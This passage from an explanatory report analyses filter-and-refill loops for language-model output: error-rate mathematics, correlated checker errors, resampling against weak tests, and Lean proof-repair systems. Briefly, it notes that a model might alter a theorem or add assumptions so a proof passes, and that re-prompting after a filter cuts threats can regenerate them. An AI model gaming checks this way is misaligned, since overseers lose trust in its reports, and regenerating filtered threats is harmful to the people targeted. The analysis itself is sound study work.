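If the filter removes the same claim twice, the model is probably returning to the same idea, and another silent deletion may not help. The user could try adding a note to their message, using a different model or starting afresh, but should first check whether the claim is wrong. Suppose that 20% of claims are wrong, and that the filter removes 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones. A third of the removed claims are then correct. If removed claims return 90% of the time when correct and 50% when wrong, almost half of the returning claims are correct.

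Similarity scores can find claims that return in different words, but "43 bookmarks are left" and "53 bookmarks are left" may score as nearly identical. For calculations, the program should also compare the numbers, or it could report a successful correction as a repeated mistake.

If a new claim contradicts a retained one, at least one of them is wrong. If the retained text says that the pupils received 115 bookmarks and the refill subtracts 105, the error is easy to trace. In other cases, the new claim may be right and the retained one an error that the filter missed. The log should therefore flag both claims for checking, because removing only the new one could leave an error in the retained text.

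A refill can also rely on a step that the filter has deleted. It might use the figure 43 without deriving it, or refer to "the equation above" when that equation is gone. A new dependency graph for the completed answer can reveal such gaps if the program drawing it can mark a premise as missing instead of linking the claim to the nearest line. The user can then ask the model for the missing step and filter it before accepting anything that depends on it.

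## What repeated rounds do to the error rate

Rubin-Toles and colleagues stopped after one round, and no published test seems to have run the loop for several rounds and labelled the claims after each. A simple model with invented rates gives an idea of what to expect, but it is not a research finding.

Treat an answer as a fixed number of positions that each hold one claim, and let *x* be the share of claims that are wrong. In each round, the filter misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong claims, and these stay. It removes the other wrong claims and a share *f* of the correct ones. The model then writes a new claim in each gap, which is wrong with probability *q*. The error rate after the round is

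*x*(1 − *d*) + *q*[*xd* + (1 − *x*)*f*]

Suppose *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, and that 20 of the first 100 claims are wrong. The filter misses 4 of these and removes 16, along with 8 of the 80 correct claims. The model fills the 24 gaps and gets 4.8 of them wrong on average, so the error rate falls from 20% to 8.8%. A second round lowers it to 5.0% and a third to 3.7%.

The rate stops falling when a round spoils as many claims as it repairs. A round repairs *xd*(1 − *q*) of the claims and spoils (1 − *x*)*fq* of them. These are equal when *x* is

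*qf* / (*d*(1 − *q*) + *qf*)

which is about 3.0% here.

This limit doesn't depend on the starting rate, so an answer that starts with 1% of its claims wrong would get worse. But if the model is as likely to make a mistake in the refill as in the first answer, one round removes a share (1 − *q*)(*d* − *f*) of the errors. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The first round then helps whenever the filter removes wrong claims at a higher rate than correct ones.

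Filtering alone would leave 4% of positions wrong, 24% empty and 72% correct. Refilling the empty positions once adds 19.2 correct claims and 4.8 wrong ones per hundred positions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than a blank.

### When the filter repeats its verdicts

The calculation assumes that the filter checks every claim independently in each round, so an error it misses once has another 80% chance of being caught. Many filters instead give the same result whenever they check the same claim. A software test does this for unchanged code, and a scoring model at temperature zero nearly does if the prompt stays the same. Once such a filter accepts a claim, the claim stays permanently. The model rewrites only the rejected claims, and it keeps rewriting them until the filter accepts something.

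Each attempt has a probability *q*(1 − *d*) of being wrong and accepted, and a probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) of being correct and accepted. If the first answer is as error-prone as the refills, the error rate therefore settles at

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))

With the same numbers, this is 0.04/0.76, or about 5.3%. For a sound checker, which misses no errors, it is zero.

The first filtering pass keeps 76 claims, of which 4 are wrong, an error rate of 5.3%. Later rounds fill the gaps with claims that have the same error rate. Compared with filtering alone, the finished text has 1.3 more wrong claims per hundred positions and 22.7 more correct ones.

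Whether verdicts repeat also determines which kind of filter mistake matters more in the long run:

| Filter | Limit with fresh verdicts | Limit with repeated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 | 1.5% | 5.0% |

If the filter judges every claim afresh each round, it eventually catches most errors, but it also keeps sending some correct claims back to be rewritten, which can introduce new errors. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore halves the error rate that repeated rounds approach. If the filter instead repeats its earlier verdict on an unchanged claim, an error it misses once is permanent, so catching more errors helps far more.

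A filter's verdict on a new claim may not be independent of its earlier verdicts either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an answer checker's mistakes on eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to the same prompt. The mistakes correlated at 0.53, so the eight answers gave as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers. The correlation was near zero for simple formatting differences such as units, but 0.38 to 0.69 for answers with more structure, such as fractions and square roots. If a filter can't parse one correct fraction, it will probably reject the next correct fraction too.

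### Mistakes that the filter never catches

Some errors may pass every time because the model and the filter share a misconception. Suppose that one in a hundred new claims is a mistake of this kind, and that the filter catches 80% of the other errors. It still judges everything else afresh and removes 10% of correct claims. The last column of this table shows the result:

| Rounds | Fresh verdicts | Repeated verdicts | Fresh verdicts, with a shared blind spot |
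|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

When the model and the filter share a blind spot, the error rate falls for about five rounds and then rises. The filter keeps removing correct claims, and one in a hundred of their replacements is an error it will never remove, so these errors accumulate.

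Errors that fool most filters seem to be common. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. With the extra verdicts, the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

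On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking the majority of nine verdicts did help. It made judges less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept correct ones, which raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 answers to choose from. Iyengar shows that, in general, when there are many answers to choose from, extra verdicts make the accepted answers less reliable if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

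*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a theory of repeated checks that tend to miss the same errors. Some errors are harder for a filter to catch than others, and those that survive the first few checks are mostly the hard ones, so each further check catches a smaller share of what remains. For example, if half of all answers are correct, and a single check accepts every correct answer and catches 70% of the wrong ones, then only 0.24% of the answers that passed five independent checks would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure would be 4.7%.

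Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and the theory describes repeated checks of an unchanged answer. Its main recommendation is to replace some of the checks with a different kind, such as another model family, a calculator or a new source of evidence. That should still apply to the re-prompting loop.

A model may still be useful as a filter for its own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside (41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4). A separate filtering call can present the model's answer as someone else's text, which may avoid part of this problem. It wouldn't help with errors that the model doesn't recognise in anyone's text.

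### Accuracy moves towards a limit

The same mathematics appears in a theory of self-correction without a filter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a revision with two probabilities: the chance *K* that a correct answer stays correct, and the chance *R* that a wrong answer becomes correct. (They call these the confidence level and the critique score.) If accuracy before a revision is *A*, accuracy afterwards is

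*AK* + (1 − *A*)*R*

If both chances stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches *R*/(1 − *K* + *R*), wherever it starts.

With *K* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.20, accuracy approaches 80% over repeated rounds. A model that starts at 70% rises to 72.5% after one round, because it loses 3.5 points by changing correct answers and gains 6 by repairing wrong ones. A model that starts at 85% falls to 83.75%. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 80%.

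The claim-level model with fresh verdicts is a special case, in which *K* = 1 − *fq* and *R* = *d*(1 − *q*). In the earlier example, *K* is 0.98 and *R* is 0.64, so the limit is 97.0% correct claims. A filter improves on plain self-correction if it directs the rewriting towards wrong claims, because that raises *R* without lowering *K* much.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated both chances from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five revisions. They report that the predicted curves closely match the measured ones, but show this only in graphs and don't give the size of the prediction error. They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets, but ran only some of the 64 combinations. In a further test with Llama 3 8B, they chose the first answers themselves to set the starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and accuracy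 converged to the same value each time.

The theory also accounts for revisions that lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on grade-school word problems fell round by round towards a lower limit. Tie and colleagues measured a larger loss with Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its attempt before trying again. Averaged over several models, Reflexion lowered accuracy on such problems from 86.5% to 67.6% without external tools, but raised it to 89.9% with them.

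A small chance of spoiling correct answers can cancel out a much larger chance of fixing wrong ones, as it can when the model is allowed to change retained claims. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

The weakest assumption is that the two chances stay constant. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, and *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two-state model, found them stable enough for prediction. But in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), open-ended answers improved in the first few rounds and then drifted, and correct answers turned wrong at an increasing rate. Accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, which may have helped keep the chances stable.

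Their result for a perfect checker may also not extend to open questions. If a checker stops the revisions as soon as an answer is correct, *K* is 1 and the theory predicts that accuracy will reach 100%, as it did in their tests. This is unsurprising for multiple-choice questions, where a model that keeps changing its answer will eventually pick the right option. On an open question, it may never find the right answer. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved an average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the model solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

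To predict the effect of another round, a user has to count repaired and spoiled answers separately, because the net result of one round is not enough. In Rubin-Toles and colleagues' experiment, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%. If the model repaired 18 answers per hundred and spoiled none, a second round with the same chances of repairing and spoiling an answer would lower the error rate to 3.6%. If it repaired 24 and spoiled 6, a second round would lower the rate only to 8.9%, almost exactly the limit for repeated rounds.

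### Resampling against imperfect tests

Resampling is the version of the loop that keeps nothing from a rejected answer. The model writes a program, tests accept or reject it, and the model starts over until a program passes. The tests give the same verdict every time they run on the same program, so the limit derived above for repeated verdicts applies, with the whole program treated as a single claim. Iyengar's formula for the best reliability resampling can reach gives the same value.

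*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests acted as the filter, and much larger sets of hidden tests determined which programs were really correct. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. The original tests used only whole numbers, so they accepted a program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers.

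Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. The models are now old and their rankings are of historical interest, but the limit on accuracy doesn't depend on which models were used, because more attempts don't make the tests better at detecting wrong programs.

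More attempts also made the accepted programs less reliable on average. The model solved the easy tasks early, so most later attempts were at tasks it could rarely solve. On a task that the model can never solve, a filter that catches 80% of wrong answers has a 67% chance of accepting a wrong answer within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten, so more attempts make the failure more likely to go unnoticed.

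Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best number of attempts when wrong programs are penalized. They scored a correct program as 1, a failure to find any passing program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a loss of up to 8. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even when the score ignored the computation used. When the loss was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The best number was often below ten, but it was much higher for some model families, especially when the loss was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

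An invented example shows why the optimum can be so low. Suppose the model gets 80% of gaps right nine times out of ten and always gets the other 20% wrong. The filter rejects 80% of wrong answers (*d* = 0.8) and 10% of correct ones (*f* = 0.1). If it rejects the first attempt, the chance that the gap is one the model always gets wrong rises from 20% to 54%. If an error does four times as much harm as a correct claim does good, a second attempt does more harm than good on average, so it is better to leave the gap. If the harm and good are equal, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third isn't.

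Later work supports a ceiling. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the chance that at least one attempt is correct keeps rising as attempts increase, but the chance of selecting a correct one levels off without a sound checker. In Iyengar's data, at least one of Llama 3 8B's many attempts was correct for 98% of MATH problems, but a majority vote chose the correct answer for only about 43%.

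Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same kind of problem in mathematics, where invalid reasoning can produce the right answer. They compared automatic marking of final answers with step-by-step marking by people. Both measures of accuracy generally rose with more samples, but a gap remained, and correct answers with flawed reasoning were more common on harder problems. Their results don't show the eventual decline that Stroebl and colleagues found when they penalized errors. They didn't test models with long chains of thought or repeated revision, so the evidence for a refill loop is indirect, but it suggests that a filter should check the steps as well as the final answer.

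Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls as models get stronger. Iyengar later measured the share of wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests accept, and found that it rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of those pass the tests. For example, if a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

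*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a fixed checker missed a larger share of errors as the model being checked became stronger. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using OpenAI models as checkers, but ran each test only once. A detection rate measured on an older model therefore probably overstates the share of errors the same checker would catch in a stronger successor.

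Adjusting the threshold can fix part of the problem when the filter uses scores, but not when it uses pass/fail tests, which have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's errors passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of 19 scoring models. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the larger model's errors passed more often for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce.

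### When to stop

A user can estimate *d*, *f* and *q* from a labelled sample:

1. Have the model answer questions like those it will face in use, and split the answers into claims.
2. Have people label every claim as correct or wrong without seeing the filter's verdicts.
3. Run the filter and calculate *d* and *f* from the labels.
4. Run the refill, label the new claims and calculate *q*.

If 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, an estimate of *d* = 0.8 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If only 20 are wrong, the margin is about 18 points. Both margins are larger if errors cluster within answers. The wrong claims should be the model's own, since planted errors may be easier to detect.

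If the filter's verdicts can vary, a user can estimate the correlation between them by running the filter twice on the same wrong claims, which Han shows is enough. Suppose the filter accepts 20% of wrong claims in each run and accepts 12% both times. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept only 4% both times. The correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.20 × 0.80), or 0.5, so many of the missed errors will survive further rounds.

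A filter that misses many errors may share the model's blind spots, or it may just be lenient. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study using questions about medical images, distinguishes the two by showing each model wrong answers from itself and from other models, with the source hidden. It then tests whether a model accepts its own errors more often, after adjusting for the model's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors are. A user choosing between filters could run the same test.

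Averages over all questions can mislead. In Iyengar's GPQA test, using nine verdicts instead of one added 4.8 points with 64 answers, but the gain forecast from the judges' average accuracy was 10.0 points. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, and the forecast was 4.6 points when it preserved this relationship. Measuring easy and hard questions separately is therefore worthwhile. The rates may also change between rounds, because *q* depends on the retained text and the filter may need recalibration, so the user should label a sample of claims after each round that will be used in practice.

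With these estimates, the user can compare the repairs and the new errors expected from each round. For the example with fresh verdicts, the numbers per hundred claims are:

| Round | Wrong claims repaired | Correct claims spoiled | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Another round is worthwhile if the net reduction in errors, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the round. Suppose an answer has ten claims, an error costs 2 dollars to fix later, and a round costs 10 cents. The third round saves about 26 cents per answer and the fourth about 9 cents, so the fourth isn't worth running. If *xd*(1 − *q*) is smaller than (1 − *x*)*fq*, the next round adds more errors than it removes and isn't worth running even if it is free.

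If the user can accept blanks, a final filtering pass without a refill gives a lower error rate. In the example, 3.7% of the claims are wrong after three rounds. The extra pass would leave 0.7% of positions wrong and 12.6% empty, mostly because the filter had removed correct claims.

The strictness of the filter should also depend on how many attempts remain. Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of real software problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct solutions and there was no second attempt to replace them. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

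Some answers need fewer rounds than others. In simulations based on measured programming results, Iyengar stopped work on each task as soon as a program passed the tests. This matched the success rate of a fixed number of attempts with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the freed computation on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. A refill loop can likewise stop once every claim passes the filter. It should also limit the attempts at any one gap, because a claim that passes after many rejections is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first attempt.

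## Proofs and code, where a program checks each part

With a sound checker, a loop that keeps rewriting rejected parts can reduce the error rate of accepted text to zero. Formal proofs have such a checker. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. A proof that the kernel accepts contains no invalid step, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. The open questions are how often the loop finishes a proof, and whether it takes less computation than writing new proofs from scratch.

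Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The compiler issues a warning but accepts the statement provisionally, so it can still check the rest of the file.

### A proof with one gap

Suppose that a rectangle has an area of 180 and a perimeter of 54, and the task is to prove that the square of its diagonal is 369. A model writes a proof with three intermediate statements. Lean rejects the proof of the second one, and a program puts the placeholder there instead:

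```lean
theorem diagonal (a b : ℝ) (h₁ : a * b = 180)
    (h₂ : 2 * (a + b) = 54) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 369 := by
  have s1 : a + b = 27 := by linarith
  have s2 : (a + b) ^ 2 = 729 := by sorry
  have s3 : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = (a + b) ^ 2 - 2 * (a * b) := by ring
  linarith
```

`linarith` automatically solves linear arithmetic, and `ring` automatically proves algebraic identities. The model had also used `linarith` for s2, but that failed because squaring is not a linear step. The file now compiles, which establishes s1 and s3, and that the conclusion is true if s2 is.

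The second call contains only the missing piece, which is to prove that (*a* + *b*)² = 729 given that *ab* = 180, 2(*a* + *b*) = 54 and *a* + *b* = 27. The model returns two commands that replace *a* + *b* with 27 and do the arithmetic. The program pastes them in, and Lean checks the whole file again.

The filters in earlier sections delete a doubtful claim and, if they use a dependency graph, every claim that depends on it. Here that would remove the conclusion along with s2. The placeholder replaces only the proof of s2 and keeps the statement, so the later steps can stay.

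### APOLLO

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *APOLLO*, describe a system that does this automatically:

1. A language model writes a complete proof.
2. A set of fixed rules repairs common syntax errors, such as keywords from an older version of Lean.
3. The program compiles the proof and locates the failures. It deletes a line if the surrounding block may work without it, deletes a whole block if the block is malformed, and inserts a placeholder where a goal remains open. It repeats this until the file compiles.
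4. Lean's automatic solvers try to fill each placeholder.
5. Each remaining gap becomes a separate lemma, together with the assumptions and earlier results available at that point. The model has a budget of 32 samples for each lemma, and its answers go through the same steps. Gaps in those answers become smaller lemmas, down to a depth that the user sets.
6. The program reassembles the pieces and checks that no placeholder remains.

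In one algebra problem, step 3 left six placeholders. The solvers filled four, and OpenAI's o4-mini filled the other two in the next round.

Ospanov and colleagues tested APOLLO on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems translated into Lean. They compared it with sampling whole proofs until one passes:

| Model | Whole proofs: samples | Solved | APOLLO: average samples | Solved |
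|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 25,600 | 64.7% | 362 | 65.6% |
| Kimina-Prover 7B | 1,024 | 70.8% | 307 | 75.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 128 | 84.9% | 63 | 84.9% |
| o3-mini | 32 | 24.6% | 8 | 40.2% |
| o4-mini | 1 | 7.0% | 15 | 46.7% |

For the first three models, which specialise in Lean proofs, the saving in samples is smaller than it looks. The published token counts for whole-proof sampling grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of samples, so they seem to include attempts made after one had already succeeded. Lean reports a success at once, and a user would stop there. Since Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 57.6% of the problems within 32 samples, stopping early would cut its average from 25,600 samples to between 9,100 and 9,700, which is still about 25 times as many as APOLLO used. Kimina-Prover's average would fall to between 300 and 400, close to APOLLO's 307, so the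 benefit there is ten more solved problems with a similar number of samples. For Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest of the three, the saving would probably disappear.

The APOLLO abstract reports that general-purpose models went from solving 3–7% of problems to over 40%, but the lower figures are for a single attempt per problem. With 32 attempts and no help from APOLLO, o3-mini solved 24.6%, which makes its gain with APOLLO about 16 points instead of 37.

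No reported run omits only step 5, so the refill's contribution is uncertain. Most of o4-mini's gain came in the first round, mainly from syntax repairs and solvers, and later rounds added little. Kimina-Prover's score rose from 63.1% without APOLLO to 68.9%, 74.2% and 75.0% as the experimenters raised the depth limit. The later increases probably come from the model's work on smaller gaps, since syntax repair can't easily explain them. Extra samples may also have contributed, because each added level allows more of them.

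### Where to cut and when to give up

Two later systems keep the placeholder but make different choices about what to cut, who fills the gap and when to abandon a proof. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a model write an ordinary mathematical solution, check it, and translate it into Lean. If four rounds of corrections don't produce a valid proof, the system starts cutting. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MathEye, which asks a person, rather than a model, about the gaps.

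| System | What it cuts | What fills a gap | When it abandons a structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Failing lines or blocks | Solvers, then the model | At the depth limit, or at once if a statement is malformed |
| MechMath | The innermost failing block, one error at a time | The model | When a gap looks unprovable or keeps reproducing itself |
| MathEye | The smallest failing block, then larger ones if the error persists | A person's yes or no | When the file fails even with placeholders |

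MechMath recompiles after every cut because one mistake can cause errors in many correct lines below it, and cutting every line that Lean flags would delete sound work. When an error lies outside any block, MechMath cuts the proof off there and adds a placeholder for whatever remains.

A model then selects the assumptions that each gap needs. Before the system tries to fill the gap, Lean checks that the new statement is well formed, and a model looks for counterexamples and missing assumptions. If the model finds a logical error, the system goes back to correcting the whole proof.

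With Gemini 3.1 Pro, MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, at an average of $18.50 per solved problem. The same model solved none of them in 32 direct attempts. MechMath also solved all four problems that Qiu and colleagues tried from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems, and 24 of 40 number theory problems from ProverBench.

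The most informative test allowed 128 model calls per problem on the first four Putnam problems. Writing one informal solution and sampling fresh Lean proofs from it solved none. Repeatedly correcting a single proof using Lean's error messages, without placeholders, solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On the three problems that both repair methods solved, they used a similar number of calls (172 without placeholders, 160 with them), but MechMath's calls cost $33 in total compared with $74. MechMath's calls cost less because it can work on each gap separately with a shorter prompt, while repeated correction carries a growing history from call to call. With only four problems, MechMath's one extra solution could be luck. There is stronger evidence that keeping a partial proof beats starting over, since both repair methods did much better than fresh sampling.

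MathEye has a person judge whether statements written in ordinary notation follow from their assumptions. It selects these statements using a graph of which statements support which others. In one example, a proof about an odd function *f* with a continuous derivative is missing the facts that *f*(0) = 0 and that the integral of the derivative from 0 to *x* is *f*(*x*) − *f*(0). Together they imply that *f*(*x*) equals the integral. MathEye has the person check only this last statement, because the other two are not needed if the person confirms it.

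MathEye completed 28 of 30 theorems from graduate examinations. Five automated systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed nine between them when they could revise their proofs for up to 20 minutes. The comparison is uneven because only MathEye had help from mathematics students, who answered a median of five questions per theorem in about three minutes. When Chen and colleagues removed MathEye's method of choosing questions, the total rose from 187 questions to 416. This test measures how much effort the method saves, but not how well a model could have filled the gaps.

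When the student says yes, MathEye adds the confirmed statement to the file as an unproved assumption, so Lean's guarantee then depends on the student being right. If 2% of confirmed statements were false, about one in ten proofs with five of them would contain at least one false assumption. In principle, the system could complete any proof by asking the student whether the theorem itself is true. It avoids this only by scoring questions for difficulty and preferring easy ones.

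### How much of this a strong model needs

Two other papers from 2026 do not prescribe how to split a problem into parts. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) start with a single call to Claude Opus 4.5 and add one component at a time, testing on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a larger set of Putnam problems in Lean. Letting the model revise its last attempt using Lean's error messages improved results the most, far more than drawing additional independent samples.

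A longer memory gave the next largest gain. The agent did best when it kept short notes on what it had learned, proving 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than when it received its last five attempts in full. Tools for searching Lean's mathematical library helped least.

In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), the model edits a proof file, and Lean returns errors and unfinished goals after each edit. When the model submits a proof that fails the final check, another call condenses the history into notes, and the model continues from the current file. The program doesn't prescribe how the model divides the proof.

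h1 and Goedel-Architect were both tested on PutnamBench's 672 problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash. h1 solved 598 at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans the lemmas and gives each to a separate agent, solved 597 at $1.47 each, with four runs per problem and informal proofs to start from. With GPT-5.2, h1 solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, and spent $81.52 on the one that MechMath missed. The comparison with MechMath involves different models, so it doesn't show which system is better designed.

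These results are evidence against using a fixed procedure to divide proofs, but not against keeping partial work. h1 preserves its file between attempts, and the agent of Requena and colleagues can write `sorry` and receive the exact goal at that point. A strong model may therefore be able to choose where to leave gaps without a separate program to divide the proof. Moalla and colleagues also found that on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending one attempt could cost less than making several. Fresh attempts still helped, because rerunning the unsolved problems usually brought results level with those of more elaborate systems.

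The interface affects results even in a simple loop. On the same 100 PutnamBench problems, the small model Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in Requena and colleagues' agent but better in h1 at an equal budget. A weak baseline can therefore make an elaborate repair system look more necessary than it is. MechMath's comparison with repeated correction may have this problem because the correction method kept no notes.

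### Gaps that no proof can fill

Lean checks that the rest of a proof follows from the statement above a placeholder. It doesn't check that the statement is true. Qiu and colleagues print a case from their Putnam runs where the goal was to show that *x*(π − *x*)/π is at most sin *x* for *x* between 0 and π. This is true, but the model's route required a further inequality for every *y* between 0 and π/2:

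*y*(π − *y*)/π ≤ 2*y*/π

MechMath's checking model tried *y* = 0.5 and found a counterexample, with the left side about 0.42 and the right side about 0.32. The file had compiled with a placeholder for the proof of this step, but the step was false, so no number of further attempts could have filled the placeholder. The system then went back to the whole proof.

False gaps become a serious obstacle when a proof has many of them. If each of six gaps has an independent 5% chance of being false, 26% of such proofs can't be completed as written, and more compute for each gap doesn't help. Testing a gap's statement with a few numbers takes little compute. Another check is to try to prove the statement's negation, which, if it succeeds, shows that the gap can't be filled.

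The program that extracts a gap can also make a true statement unprovable by dropping an assumption. In the rectangle example, (*a* + *b*)² = 729 follows easily from *a* + *b* = 27. If the second call included only the area, 180, the statement would be false for most rectangles, so no model could prove it.

A gap can also be true but useless. If the only error is near the start of a proof, cutting the proof off there may leave a placeholder for the entire theorem. When a gap produces an identical gap, MechMath counts this as a lack of progress and tries a direct proof again. After a fixed number of such failures, it gives up on the theorem.

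All these systems depend on the first draft having a workable plan. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that APOLLO is less likely to repair a proof that omits critical lemmas or takes the wrong approach. A draft can still make true claims that belong to a bad approach, but a sound checker leaves such a proof unfinished instead of letting the error go undetected, which is much safer.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

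The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. One of APOLLO's successful repairs seems to prove a mistranslated problem. In the intended problem, the sum of five consecutive even numbers is 4 less than the sum of the first eight odd numbers, which is 64. The task is to show that the smallest of the five, *a*, is 8.

The Lean version lacks brackets around the terms of each sum, so Lean adds up only the first part of each term and reads the condition as 5*a* + 2*k* = 53, where *k* is an unrelated whole number. Since *a* is even, the left side is even and can't equal 53. The repaired proof derives this contradiction and concludes that *a* = 8, but the same contradictory assumptions would also prove that *a* = 9. The proof is valid, so Lean correctly accepts it, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved.

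A system can look for such mistakes by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, or by trying to disprove the statement. Moalla and colleagues found several faulty entries in a public collection of formal conjectures with the second method. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, that lacked a hypothesis and was false as written.

Neither method catches a statement that is true but weaker than the intended one, so a person still has to compare the two. The final check must also confirm that the model hasn't altered the theorem or added assumptions while editing. h1 uses a separate validation program for this, and Requena and colleagues add a model to review any proof that compiles.

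### Programs and tests

The same procedure can repair ordinary code. A program can keep the functions that pass their tests, replace a failing one with an empty stub, and have the model write only that function again. But passing a test shows only that a function works on the inputs tested, so functions kept this way are less reliable than parts of a proof that Lean has accepted.

An invented example shows the effect on computation separately from the effect on errors. Suppose a program has three functions, and the model writes each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each function has its own tests, which accept every correct version and reject 80% of wrong ones.

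| Procedure | Functions written on average | Accepted programs with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole program until all tests pass | 6.8 | 22% |
| Rewrite only the functions that fail | 3.9 | 22% |

Keeping the functions that pass their tests reduces the code the model has to write by over 40%, but it doesn't make the accepted program more reliable. Only better tests can do that, because incomplete tests limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes.

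The saving also depends on knowing which part failed. Lean reports the line of an error and the goal still to be proved. A test of a whole program may report only that the output was 15 instead of 25, not which function is wrong. If the model then rewrites a correct function, it may break that function, and the original error remains.

A theorem statement in Lean also specifies exactly what a replacement proof must establish. A function's name and input types specify much less about what the function should do. One function might return a price in cents while the function that calls it treats it as dollars, and each could pass its own tests. Someone using this procedure would also need to test the connections between functions, and should rerun all the tests after each replacement. Even then, repeated revision can introduce security flaws that ordinary tests don't cover.

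Retained code is also more useful when the error is small. When Zhang and colleagues planted a single wrong token in correct programs, GPT-4.1 nano did about as well by editing the function as by rewriting it, and editing took a third as many sequential steps. The diffusion models' own failed programs often needed a different approach, so keeping most of their text would have helped less.

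## Re-prompting after harmful text has been removed

When a filter removes harmful passages, re-prompting can bring them back because the user's original request called for them. Removed mistakes sometimes return too, but because the model hasn't changed. In the library problem, the user wants a correct answer, so a completion that follows the request is also a good one. But if a user requests a letter threatening a neighbour, and the filter cuts the threats and returns the rest to the model with the original request, the model can finish the letter only by writing new threats.

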